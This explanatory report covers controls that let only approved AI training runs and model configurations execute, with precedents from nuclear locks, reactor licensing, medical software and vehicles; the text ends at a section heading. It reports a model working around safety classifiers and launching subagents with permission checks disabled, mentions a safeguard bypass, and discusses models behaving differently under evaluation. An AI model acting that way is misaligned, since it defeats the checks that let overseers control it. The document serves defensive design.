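# Technical controls that let only authorised AI training runs and model configurations run

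## What is authorised, by whom, and where a machine can refuse

Technical authorisation controls are software or chip mechanisms that stop a computer from training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) model unless a named party has approved that particular job. Some of these mechanisms already work in commercial products, but many of the others exist only as designs.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a program combines with an input to produce an output. A training run is one computation that produces or changes those numbers, with its own code, data, objective (the score that training tries to improve) and compute budget. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run. Fine-tuning is a further run, usually far smaller, that adapts an existing checkpoint with new data. Inference is the use of weights without changing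 them, as when a chatbot answers a question. Engineers usually measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain that this total depends on the model's architecture and number of weights, the amount of data, how often the run reuses that data, and the training algorithm. They add that people who want to control AI focus on computing hardware because chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, and an owner can keep others from using them, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share.

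*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that developers should consider more than which files to publish. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane proposed limits on modifying and reproducing the model as well as on using it, since a user who can retrain the weights can remove the other limits. Publishing most of the information and withholding a piece works badly. When Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, users could find substitutes online. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed putting controls in the chip rather than on the developer's servers. Its example design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre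 chip. The module blocks the chip if its firmware is out of date or if it lacks a current operating licence (a signed, expiring permission to use the chip) where one applies. CNAS cited the iPhone as a device that already blocks unauthorised apps, but conceded that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions of such protections to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

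### Why approving the weights is not enough

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies the release, describes them as "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is open to the general public, while Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted people and organisations. The two differ in the safeguards around the weights, above all the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block requests that look dangerous.

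Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's release announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*. When Fable's safeguards intervened during testing, another model usually took over (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 for biology), and Anthropic thinks this likely lowered Fable's scores. The same switch happens for ordinary users, so a request to write an exploit for a software flaw goes to an Opus model. The product sold as Fable 5.1 therefore includes the weights of other models and a rule for handing work to them. Its behaviour also depends on the system prompt (standing text that precedes every conversation). In Anthropic's tests on its own website, safety instructions in that prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

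A permission that named only the weights would therefore cover both products. If Fable 5.1 were approved for public use on that basis, a machine checking the weights would also let the public use Mythos 5.1. The permission has to specify a model configuration, meaning the weights and everything else that shapes how they behave in use, including the system prompt, added adapters (small sets of extra weights), tools, safeguards, settings and serving software.

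Product names don't identify model configurations precisely enough to authorise them. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive" safeguards in the summary of its system card, but as having none where it explains its tests. Life scientists in the company's verification programme get a version with some safeguards adjusted for professional research and the rest left in place. There is also a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, as well as snapshots from various points in training. A human reader can tell from context which version is meant, but a machine checking authorisation needs a separate entry for each.

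A classifier blocks requests to a model, and an authorisation control prevents anyone from loading a configuration from which the classifier has been removed.

### Four steps and one fine-tuning job

Any control of this kind has to identify a training run or model configuration, get a decision on whether to authorise it, bind that decision to it, and enforce the decision at a point where a machine can refuse to run it. Suppose a seed company wants to fine-tune a developer's model, which has 70 billion weights, on 100 million tokens (word fragments) of field-trial reports. Shevlane anticipated this arrangement, in which the customer modifies the model without ever holding the weights and the developer vets each proposed change.

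A training job can be identified by the digests of its files. A digest is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and with a sound formula, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. The seed company's request lists the digests of the starting checkpoint, the training code and the data, along with the objective and a compute budget. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. For 70 billion weights and 100 million tokens, that comes to 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the request might ask for a ceiling of 5 × 10¹⁹. Once someone signs this list, it is called a manifest.

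Then a person or a committee decides whether to approve the data, and cryptography can't help them decide. Matching digests prove that the data on the machine is the data the reviewer had. If the reviewer overlooked a few hundred pages of virology among the field trials, the digests will still match.

The reviewer binds the decision to the job with a digital signature, which is computed over the manifest using a private key, a secret number that the reviewer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, and changing a single character makes the signature invalid. The signature stays valid after the first run, however, so the company could present the same approval again next month and train a second time. To prevent this, the manifest includes a nonce, a number used only once. The system records every nonce it accepts and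 rejects any manifest that repeats one.

An admission check enforces authorisation by comparing a requested job with the approved ones and accepting or refusing it. The scheduler that assigns chips is an obvious place for this check. It recomputes the digests, verifies the signature, looks up the nonce, and assigns chips only if all three checks pass. If someone has swapped one field report for another, the digests don't match and the run does not start.

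The scheduler is itself software, though, and an administrator could replace it with a version that approves everything. Two hardware features help guard against this. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Attestation is a statement from the hardware about which software it has loaded, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in. The requester sends a fresh nonce (a number used only once) that the signed reply must include, so an old reply can't be reused. The developer can keep the starting checkpoint encrypted and release the decryption key only after an attestation shows that the approved software is loaded.

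The run produces a new checkpoint, whose digest nobody could have listed in advance. The seed company had permission to make the checkpoint, but to serve it to users, the company must repeat the same steps for a model configuration.

Wherever the check runs, the job must not be able to interfere with it. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, and very rare cases of it launching subordinate agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Those checks governed the model's actions rather than which model could run, but an admission check that a job could interfere with would have the same weakness.

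### Prevention, detection and two kinds of list

An admission check prevents forbidden activity, while detection finds it during or after the fact and leaves the remedy to someone else. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes hardware for both. With location verification, a chip answers a ping from a server in a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This gives officials information about the chip's location but doesn't stop it from working. Offline licensing prevents unlicensed use, because the chip uses up a licence as it computes and slows down or turns off when the licence runs out.

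For training, late detection is a poor substitute for prevention, because the run may already have produced a file of weights that people can copy. Late detection is more tolerable for inference, because an operator who discovers the wrong configuration on a server can at least stop it from responding. Prevention also burdens honest users, since a lost key or a broken licence server halts approved work too.

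The designer also has to decide whether the control refuses cases nobody has considered, as an allowlist does, or lets them through, as a blocklist does. American export controls on chips show how a blocklist fails. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of blacklisted organisations. But CNAS points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators can take years to uncover it and add it to the list.

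Model files make this imbalance worse. Flipping the last bit of one weight in a banned model barely changes its behaviour but gives the file a new digest that is on no list. An allowlist would refuse the altered file, but it would also refuse every harmless new model that no one has reviewed yet. It would still depend on naming the right object. In one reported smuggling case, a shell company in Malaysia ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A list of approved buyers that included the company would have allowed the order.

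### Who can hold the power to refuse

The developer knows most about the model, but its control is limited. On its own servers it can tell one configuration from another, change the rules and cut off a customer. Those rules bind its staff and users but not its rivals. They barely bind anyone who holds a copy of the weights, because the developer cannot watch what people do with a local copy, and Shevlane expects licence keys for downloaded software to be less secure than controls on a server. No technical control binds the developer itself unless an outsider holds one of the keys. A cloud operator can refuse chips to its tenants, including AI developers, but it cannot restrict a company with its own data centres, and a tenant it turns away can try another cloud.

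A chip maker can restrict what any buyer, in any country, runs on its chips if it built the control mechanism into them. It cannot control competitors' chips or chips already in use that lack the necessary hardware. Because a chip only performs arithmetic, distinguishing an approved fine-tuning job from an unapproved one also requires trustworthy software that links the arithmetic to a manifest. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of technical work.

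Governments can bind all these companies by law within their jurisdiction, and sometimes beyond it; American chip controls, for example, follow American components and tools abroad. But a government usually enforces its decisions through machines that someone else runs, which caused trouble in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which, like their 5.1 successors, share one underlying model. On 12 June it received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was clear, but Anthropic had no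 reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The order had followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had since trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The fix it described was a configuration change to the safeguards around the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the undertakings in his letter, which are to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and releases, and to report malicious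 activity. These concern the company's conduct, and a server cannot compare the model it is loading with them, so the approval was not yet an authorisation that a machine could check.

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it. It argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new deployments. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. CNA reported that Sam Altman, head of the rival developer OpenAI, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". An operating licence works the same way whether the manufacturer or a regulator issues it, so the technology does not determine who should decide. In response to the criticism that structured access concentrates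 power in developers, Shevlane proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

A group of governments could require that certain runs have the consent of several members. Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control of risky training runs as an enforcement option. For the seed company's job, the admission check would accept a manifest only with, say, three valid signatures out of a possible five. Such a group can bind its members and the companies under their law, but it can bind an outside state only to the extent that the state needs the members' chips. That dependence could be strong for now. CNAS notes that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would have to agree for every new cutting-edge chip to carry the mechanism.

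## How nuclear weapons, reactors, medical software, vehicles and radios are kept to approved states

Engineers were building machines that block unapproved jobs long before AI. These older controls cover devices from hydrogen bombs to Wi-Fi routers. Unlike most of the AI proposals, they have a record of failures to learn from, few of which involved anyone breaking a code.

### Permissive action links

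At the start of the 1960s the United States kept hundreds of nuclear weapons in allied countries under token American guard. Inspectors in Germany and Turkey found an allied aircraft ready for take-off with working nuclear weapons on board, a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry on the tarmac. The sentry planned to shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission. Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead. Anderson (2020) tells this story in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, to explain why President Kennedy ordered technical controls on the 7,000 weapons then dispersed to NATO commands.

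The resulting lock is the permissive action link (PAL). The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* defines it as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. The codes grew from four digits to six and then twelve. A person trying one four-digit code per second would get through all 10,000 in under three hours, so a short code is only safe if the lock limits the number of guesses. Ten guesses have a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a four-digit code and a one in 100 billion chance of hitting a twelve-digit code. Later American PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and it then has to go back to the factory.

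A thief is more likely to bypass a weapon's lock than guess its code. A competent technician could have wired around the earliest permissive action links (PALs), so designers put later ones deep inside the warhead and built them so that tampering would damage the weapon. Some weapons have an active protection system that detects attempts to reach critical parts and automatically destroys those parts. Some also have a command disablement system, which lets guards disable the weapon by hand. On the B61 bomb, guards do this by pulling a handle on the side, according to *nuclear safety*, an edition of Crawford's newsletter.

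A technician who opened a bomb to replace its power supply might learn its unlock code, so the weapons could not all share one code. But the president needed to be able to unlock thousands of them with a single order, and later to unlock chosen groups. According to Anderson, the designers needed a way to derive each bomb's code from a universal code so that nobody could work out the universal code from a single bomb's code. American systems now do this with public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind digital signatures.

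To detonate, a warhead needs the correct code, an unambiguous command from the officer in charge, and a signal from its surroundings that it is on its way to a target, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Someone with a stolen warhead and its code would therefore still have to imitate the launch. In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) notes that these signals come from outside the tamper-resistant barrier, so a thief could presumably fake them.

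Under the two-person rule, anyone with access to a nuclear weapon must have a second cleared person present, and each must know the task well enough to notice the other doing something wrong. Minuteman missiles, which are kept in underground silos in the United States, combine this rule with codes. The crew uses a code to enable the missile and then gives a "launch vote", as Air Force Global Strike Command describes it. The codes come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command. The Air Force changes them every year by opening the launch sites, which can take up to 20 hours and requires extra guards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

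### Always and never

Under what insiders call the always/never rule, a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorised use but can also prevent authorised use if it fails. The American armed services at first opposed permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, partly because a malfunction could leave them with useless weapons in a war. Twenty years after PAL development began, about half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks.

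An enemy could also exploit the lock by killing the people who hold the codes. Blair (2014), a former Minuteman launch officer and later Princeton researcher, describes declassified studies that concluded a small number of Soviet weapons could destroy the American leadership and its means of sending launch orders. Successive American presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders refused to delegate, and instead built deep bunkers and a "dead hand" system that automated retaliation. The British government put the arming material in safes on its submarines, along with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons.

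Secret sharing, which Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979, is a more precise way to share the power. Several people hold pieces of a code, and a chosen number of them can reconstruct it. Suppose the code is 7. A dealer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three officers one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two officers can draw the line and read off the 7. One officer alone can draw a line from his point to any number on the axis, so he can't tell which is the code. If the dealer hides the line in a plane and gives cabinet ministers points on the line and generals points elsewhere on the plane, the same code can be recovered by two ministers, by three generals, or by one minister and two generals.

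The mathematics does not determine how many keyholders there should be. Anderson notes that there must be enough for two to survive a war, and that a commander's death must not leave his deputy with both halves of the key. An article in the national security publication War on the Rocks argues that no command system can combine tight control with the flexibility needed to fight a war. It recommends relying less on limited nuclear strikes, because the risk of unauthorised launches grows after the first such strike.

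### The all-zero code

In 2004 Blair alleged that the Air Force had kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at 00000000 until 1977 because it worried more about obstacles to a quick launch than about an unauthorised one. When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) described this exchange, relying on a report in *Foreign Policy*.

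Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own technical manual from June 1973. According to the manual, the eight code switches on the launch-enable panel were set to zero "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. The crew only had to turn a switch to "enable". In 1977 Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, installed new panels that needed a code sent with the launch order. It wanted to save on staff by letting one of the two officers sleep on duty, so it needed a technical substitute for the two-person rule.

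Other writers doubt parts of this account. Crawford thinks the story is unlikely to be true as first reported, and suggests the zeros may date from a transitional period before the lock officially entered service. Bellovin says Blair confused PALs, which are inside the warhead, with the use controls on the launch vehicle. But the zeros don't surprise him, because the Pentagon so feared that a malfunction would block a launch.

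Blair's manual is good evidence about the digits on the panel, and the Air Force's denial, as reported, doesn't explain the manual. But where the code was kept matters more than what the digits were. Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, as Blair quotes it, lists "removing the launch enable code" from the launch control centre as one purpose of the change. Until then the crew had the code in the room with them, so a random number would have restrained them no better than zeros.

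Bellovin and Anderson disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop. Bellovin maintains that PALs guarded against the physical capture of weapons and had nothing to do with American launch officers. Anderson says the government gave Congress that explanation to win support for the policy, but that rogue American officers topped the list of worries drawn up by Kennedy's science adviser. The disagreement matters for design because staff can hold the code if the lock is meant only to stop thieves, but not if it is also meant to stop them.

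### Five checkers who each miss one error in ten

Having several people check for the same dangerous mistake can be less reliable than multiplying their individual error rates suggests. If each of five people overlooks the mistake one time in ten, multiplying those rates gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five overlook it. Anderson writes that the US Air Force accepted this reasoning until 2007, when it lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours.

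A plane carrying cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana had six with live nuclear warheads on board by mistake. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. Handlers in the storage area worked from an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew moved the missiles before the inspection was finished, and the crew responsible for checking the warheads through the glass portholes did not do so. The driver called in the identification numbers to a control centre, where nobody checked them. The navigator inspected only the wing without the live missiles. After landing, the plane sat unguarded for nine hours before anyone noticed the mistake.

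The multiplication works only if the checkers' errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each checker trusts the others and nobody looks properly on one occasion in twenty, each person might still miss one error in ten overall. But all five would miss the same error about once in twenty times, which is 5,000 times as often as the multiplication predicts, and adding a sixth checker would hardly help.

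Warhead designers try hard to make safety devices fail independently. Each firing set contains two "stronglinks", switches that respond only to a particular pattern of pulses, to keep stray electricity from a crash or a lightning strike away from the detonators. The two typically need different patterns, so that a flaw in one doesn't defeat the other. If each let a stray current through in one accident in 1,000, and the failures were independent, the pair would just meet the Department of Defense's limit of one nuclear detonation per million accidents. Two engineers who approve an AI training run after reading the same summary are much less independent than two stronglinks.

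### Reactors and the changes that need permission

A reactor's licence sets out a range of permitted states. Under US federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36, each operating licence includes technical specifications. Some are safety limits on measurements such as temperature and pressure, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. Automatic devices are set to shut the reactor down before it reaches a safety limit.

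Other specifications, called limiting conditions for operation, set out which equipment must be working. When a condition isn't met, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. A typical remedy gives the plant 72 hours to repair one of two emergency cooling trains, which avoids an unnecessary shutdown when a single pump breaks. Shutting down also carries risk, because the fuel keeps producing heat and still needs cooling.

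Keeping these systems in approved states often depends on people rather than on equipment that blocks unapproved ones. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators had left valves closed on the emergency feedwater lines, although the specifications did not allow the reactor to run that way. They discovered the closed valves eight minutes into the accident.

A plant changes over the decades, and asking permission for each new valve would be impractical. A companion rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the operator make a change without prior approval if it leaves the technical specifications alone and meets none of eight criteria. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the safety analysis covers, the possibility of a new type of accident, and any change to the design limits for the barriers around the fuel. They also include a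 departure from the approved method of evaluation, so an operator who can't show that a change is safe with that method needs approval before using a more favourable one.

But the operator applies the criteria itself, and the NRC inspects only a sample of the results. Southern California Edison used this process when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011 and did not seek a licence amendment for the new design as a whole. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in both units. Edison closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing a chance in 2009 to catch weaknesses in the company's evaluation.

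An approval can also be too detailed. For a newer kind of licence, the NRC certifies a standard design and puts its most important features in a category called Tier 1, which a builder can't depart from without approval. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that some applicants put more into Tier 1 than necessary, and then needed approval for changes of "minimal safety significance". The NRC cites the construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, where some change requests may not have mattered to safety. It now wants to allow certain departures from Tier 1 without an exemption.

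That change is part of a proposed rule, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would amend the part of the code that contains both 50.36 and 50.59. The NRC issued it in July 2026 and aims to finalise it around the end of the year or early in 2027. More flexible rules depend more on reviewers' judgement, and the agency is losing experienced reviewers. One of its commissioners told Congress in May that "interns and fellows" would replace the senior staff who had left, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

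Approving a common change once can reduce the number of reviewers needed. New NRC rules for contested hearings put ordinary licence amendments on a track that usually takes 12 months, and those that rely on a pre-approved standard change to the technical specifications on a faster one, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

A sound approval is also of little use if its holder can alter it. In 2007 congressional investigators set up a bogus company and obtained a real NRC licence to buy radioactive isotopes. The licence came on ordinary paper. According to Anderson, the investigators altered the permitted quantity and ordered dozens of industrial gauges containing material for a "dirty bomb". The signed manifest described earlier would have exposed the alteration but not the bogus company.

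### Medical software that may change within a plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule is a poor fit for machine-learning software, which manufacturers want to retrain. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Manufacturers can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application.

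Under the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled software, issued in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing its software should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. For example, the plan for a program that finds signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a reserved set of test scans. If it finds only 90%, the manufacturer has to keep the old version in use. Adding tumour detection would give the program a new purpose, so the manufacturer would have to apply to the FDA again, however well the new version performed.

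This may be the most useful precedent for AI training, because a reviewer can approve the procedure that will produce a checkpoint, and the tests it must pass, before the checkpoint exists and its digest can be listed. However, the manufacturer runs those tests itself. Deviating from the plan is illegal, but the hospital's computer may have no control that blocks the update.

The FDA accepted such plans before the law changed. In 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, a program that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications. Updates within a plan need no new application, so the FDA's public list of authorised devices doesn't show how later versions performed, which makes it harder to judge how well the plans protect patients.

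### Radios, cars and engine software

A software update can change a software-defined radio's frequency, power or type of signal, so it could make an approved radio illegal. A Federal Communications Commission rule, 47 CFR 2.944, requires manufacturers to take steps to ensure that only software approved with the radio can load into the transmitter. The software must also keep users within the approved radio settings. Manufacturers can choose the method, such as a digital signature on the software, but must describe it when applying for approval. This is the kind of admission check that AI proposals envisage, and it blocks any software that has not been approved.

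Wi-Fi routers, which fall under related FCC rules, show that such a lock can block legitimate software and still let users exceed approved limits. In 2016 the manufacturer TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 because users of some of its routers could change a setting and transmit at more than the approved power. In response to FCC security requirements, the company had also begun to block all outside software on its routers, including open-source software that many owners used legitimately. The FCC wanted to control only a few radio settings, but locking the entire device was the easiest way for TP-Link to comply. The settlement also committed TP-Link to work on allowing outside software again.

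UN Regulation 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, requires car makers to run an audited system for managing software updates, including those sent over the air. It also introduced an identification number, the RXSWIN, for software that affects a vehicle's approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and look up which software versions it should contain. The number must change when an update requires a new or extended approval. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

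However, the manufacturer assigns the RXSWIN rather than computing it from the software, so someone could alter the code and the car would still display the right number. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to protect the number or the software versions against unauthorised changes and to keep data for checking the software's integrity, and the number's reliability depends on how well they do this.

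During California's smog check, a periodic emissions inspection, equipment plugged into the car reads a checksum that the engine computer calculates from its own software. A checksum is like a digest but often much easier to forge. Since July 2021, a car has failed the inspection if the state finds software that neither came from the original manufacturer nor was approved by the California Air Resources Board. The owner has to restore approved software to pass.

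The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over the previous decade, which generally involves reprogramming the engine computer. A smog check can detect reprogramming by reading a checksum of the engine software, but the engine computer reports that checksum itself. A tuner who can rewrite the software may also be able to make it report the original value. Attestation by separate, protected hardware is meant to prevent this.

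A checksum cannot detect cheating that is built into the original software. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only while the test lasted. Because the manufacturer had installed this software itself, a checksum comparison would have flagged only cars whose software had later been changed. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation would present the same problem, because its weights would still match the approved digest.

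### Rules that carry over, and one assumption

The strongest of these controls block operation by default. A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a nuclear weapon inert until someone enters the right code, and a software-defined radio should reject unapproved software. The people a lock restrains must also not hold the means to open it, which was the concern in the dispute over whether Minuteman launch codes were set to all zeros. An AI developer would therefore keep the signing key away from the team that wants to start the run.

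Splitting the authority to approve helps only to the extent that the approvers examine different evidence. For example, one reviewer could inspect the data while another repeats the safety tests. If three approvers all rely on the same report, their combined approval may be little more reliable than one approver's.

Approving a range of configurations is also often better than approving a single one. If an approval lists only digests, a training team needs a new approval even to fix a harmless bug. An approval could instead allow such changes unless they meet listed criteria, as reactor rules do, and require the result to pass set tests, as the FDA's plans do. Someone still has to decide whether a change falls inside the range, and San Onofre is a warning against leaving that decision to the company that wants to make the change.

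Designers must also choose what happens when the check fails. A stolen bomb permanently disables itself, while a car may return to the previous version of its software. Refusing a training run usually wastes only time and money, so the system can simply not start it. A service that people rely on should probably fall back to the last approved configuration, unless that configuration has also lost approval.

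These regimes also assume that the locked object is scarce, which may not hold for AI. The six bombs that left Minot were missing from the base, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. Even the rules for software rely on scarce hardware. California can check an engine's code because the owner has to bring in the car, and the FCC can trace an illegal signal to a transmitter.

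The choice of precedents therefore matters. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed the rules for several dangerous technologies, including reactors and medical devices, in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They focused on biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they judged closest to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly these can spread.

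## Describing a run or configuration so that a machine can check it

The digests in an AI manifest are computed from the files that the machine is about to use, whereas a car's RXSWIN is assigned by the manufacturer. A manifest protects only the components it lists, so someone has to decide which components to list and how much each may vary.

### Building a manifest

For a deployed model, the manifest contains digests of the weights, any adapters, the system prompt, the safeguard classifiers, the tool permissions (a file listing the programs and websites the model may use) and the serving code, which loads the weights and handles requests. It also records settings, such as the maximum answer length. If some requests go to a different model, as they do with Fable 5.1, the manifest must also include the rule for routing them and an entry for the other model.

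A system can combine all these digests into one root digest, which is short enough to sign and log. A common method is a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. A toy version with three-digit digests could combine two digests by multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last three digits. The digests of the weights and adapters, for example, give 7 × 412 + 77 = 2,961, which becomes 961.

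| Components | Digests | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, adapters | 412, 077 | 961 |
| System prompt, safeguard classifiers | 530, 268 | 978 |
| Tool permissions, settings | 905, 341 | 676 |
| Serving code, hand-over rule | 689, 154 | 977 |

In the next round, 961 and 978 give 705, while 676 and 977 give 709. Those two results give the root digest, 644.

If an operator changes one line of the system prompt from "Ask before running code" to "Run code without asking", the prompt's digest changes from 530 to 391. The digest of its pair then changes from 978 to 005, the next one up from 705 to 732, and the root from 644 to 833. A machine that requires the root to be 644 will not load the configuration. Comparing the two trees shows that the system prompt changed, but not whether the change mattered, because correcting a spelling mistake would also have produced a new root.

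The toy rule is easy to cheat because about one prompt in 1,000 has the digest 530 by chance. SHA-256, a standard formula for real digests, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results.

A training manifest like the seed company's also needs to include the run's settings, in addition to the code version, starting checkpoint, data, objective and compute ceiling. The objective may need its own digest. In reinforcement learning, a separate program or model scores the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A run that rewards fixing security flaws could use the same training code and data as one that rewards exploiting them. To enforce the compute ceiling, the machine has to keep counting the compute used after the run starts.

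Training programs usually shuffle their data, and a digest of the records in sequence would change with every shuffle. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) avoids this by computing a digest for each record and adding the digests together. In a simplified example, the digests 530, 268 and 905 add up to 1,703 in any order, or 703 after dropping the thousands. Subtracting 268 removes the middle record without reprocessing the others. Sentry keeps a separate sum for each data supplier, so it can check each supplier's signature even when the suppliers' records are mixed.

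The sum is complete only after the whole dataset has passed through the graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that trains most AI models, and by then the run has already used the data. To refuse bad data before training starts, an admission check would need to read the whole dataset first. A sum that ignores order is also the same whether the data was shuffled randomly or someone chose the order deliberately.

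### Model signing as companies practise it

Companies already sign models, mainly so that users can detect altered files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard format for doing so. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the bundle with its digest and covers the whole list with one signature. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a file's path with its digest, so if two files swap names, they no longer match the signed list, even if their contents are unchanged.

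The signature file uses the format of Sigstore, an open-source signing system. A publisher can sign with its own key or by logging in with an existing account. If it logs in, Sigstore ties the signature to that account's identity and records it in a log. To check a model signed through an account, a user runs a command that specifies the signature file, the expected identity and the login provider, as shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The user must specify the expected identity because an attacker can produce a valid signature under their own name.

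Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, signs every model it hosts in its NGC Catalog as part of publishing it. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* page calls signing an "experimental feature" that may still change in incompatible ways. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Signing ML Artifacts*, which sets out successive maturity levels for adopters.

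These signatures show who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. They don't show that anyone approved it for a particular use, and a user who skips the verification command can load the model anyway. Signing would work as an authorisation control only if the serving software refused to load any model without a valid signature from the approver.

The signed bundle would also have to cover the system prompt, classifiers and tool permissions. A company that offers a model through its own servers may keep these in separate systems, outside the folder of model files. For training, the bundle would need details such as the data sources and the hardware used, which Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add in June 2025.

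### What checking costs

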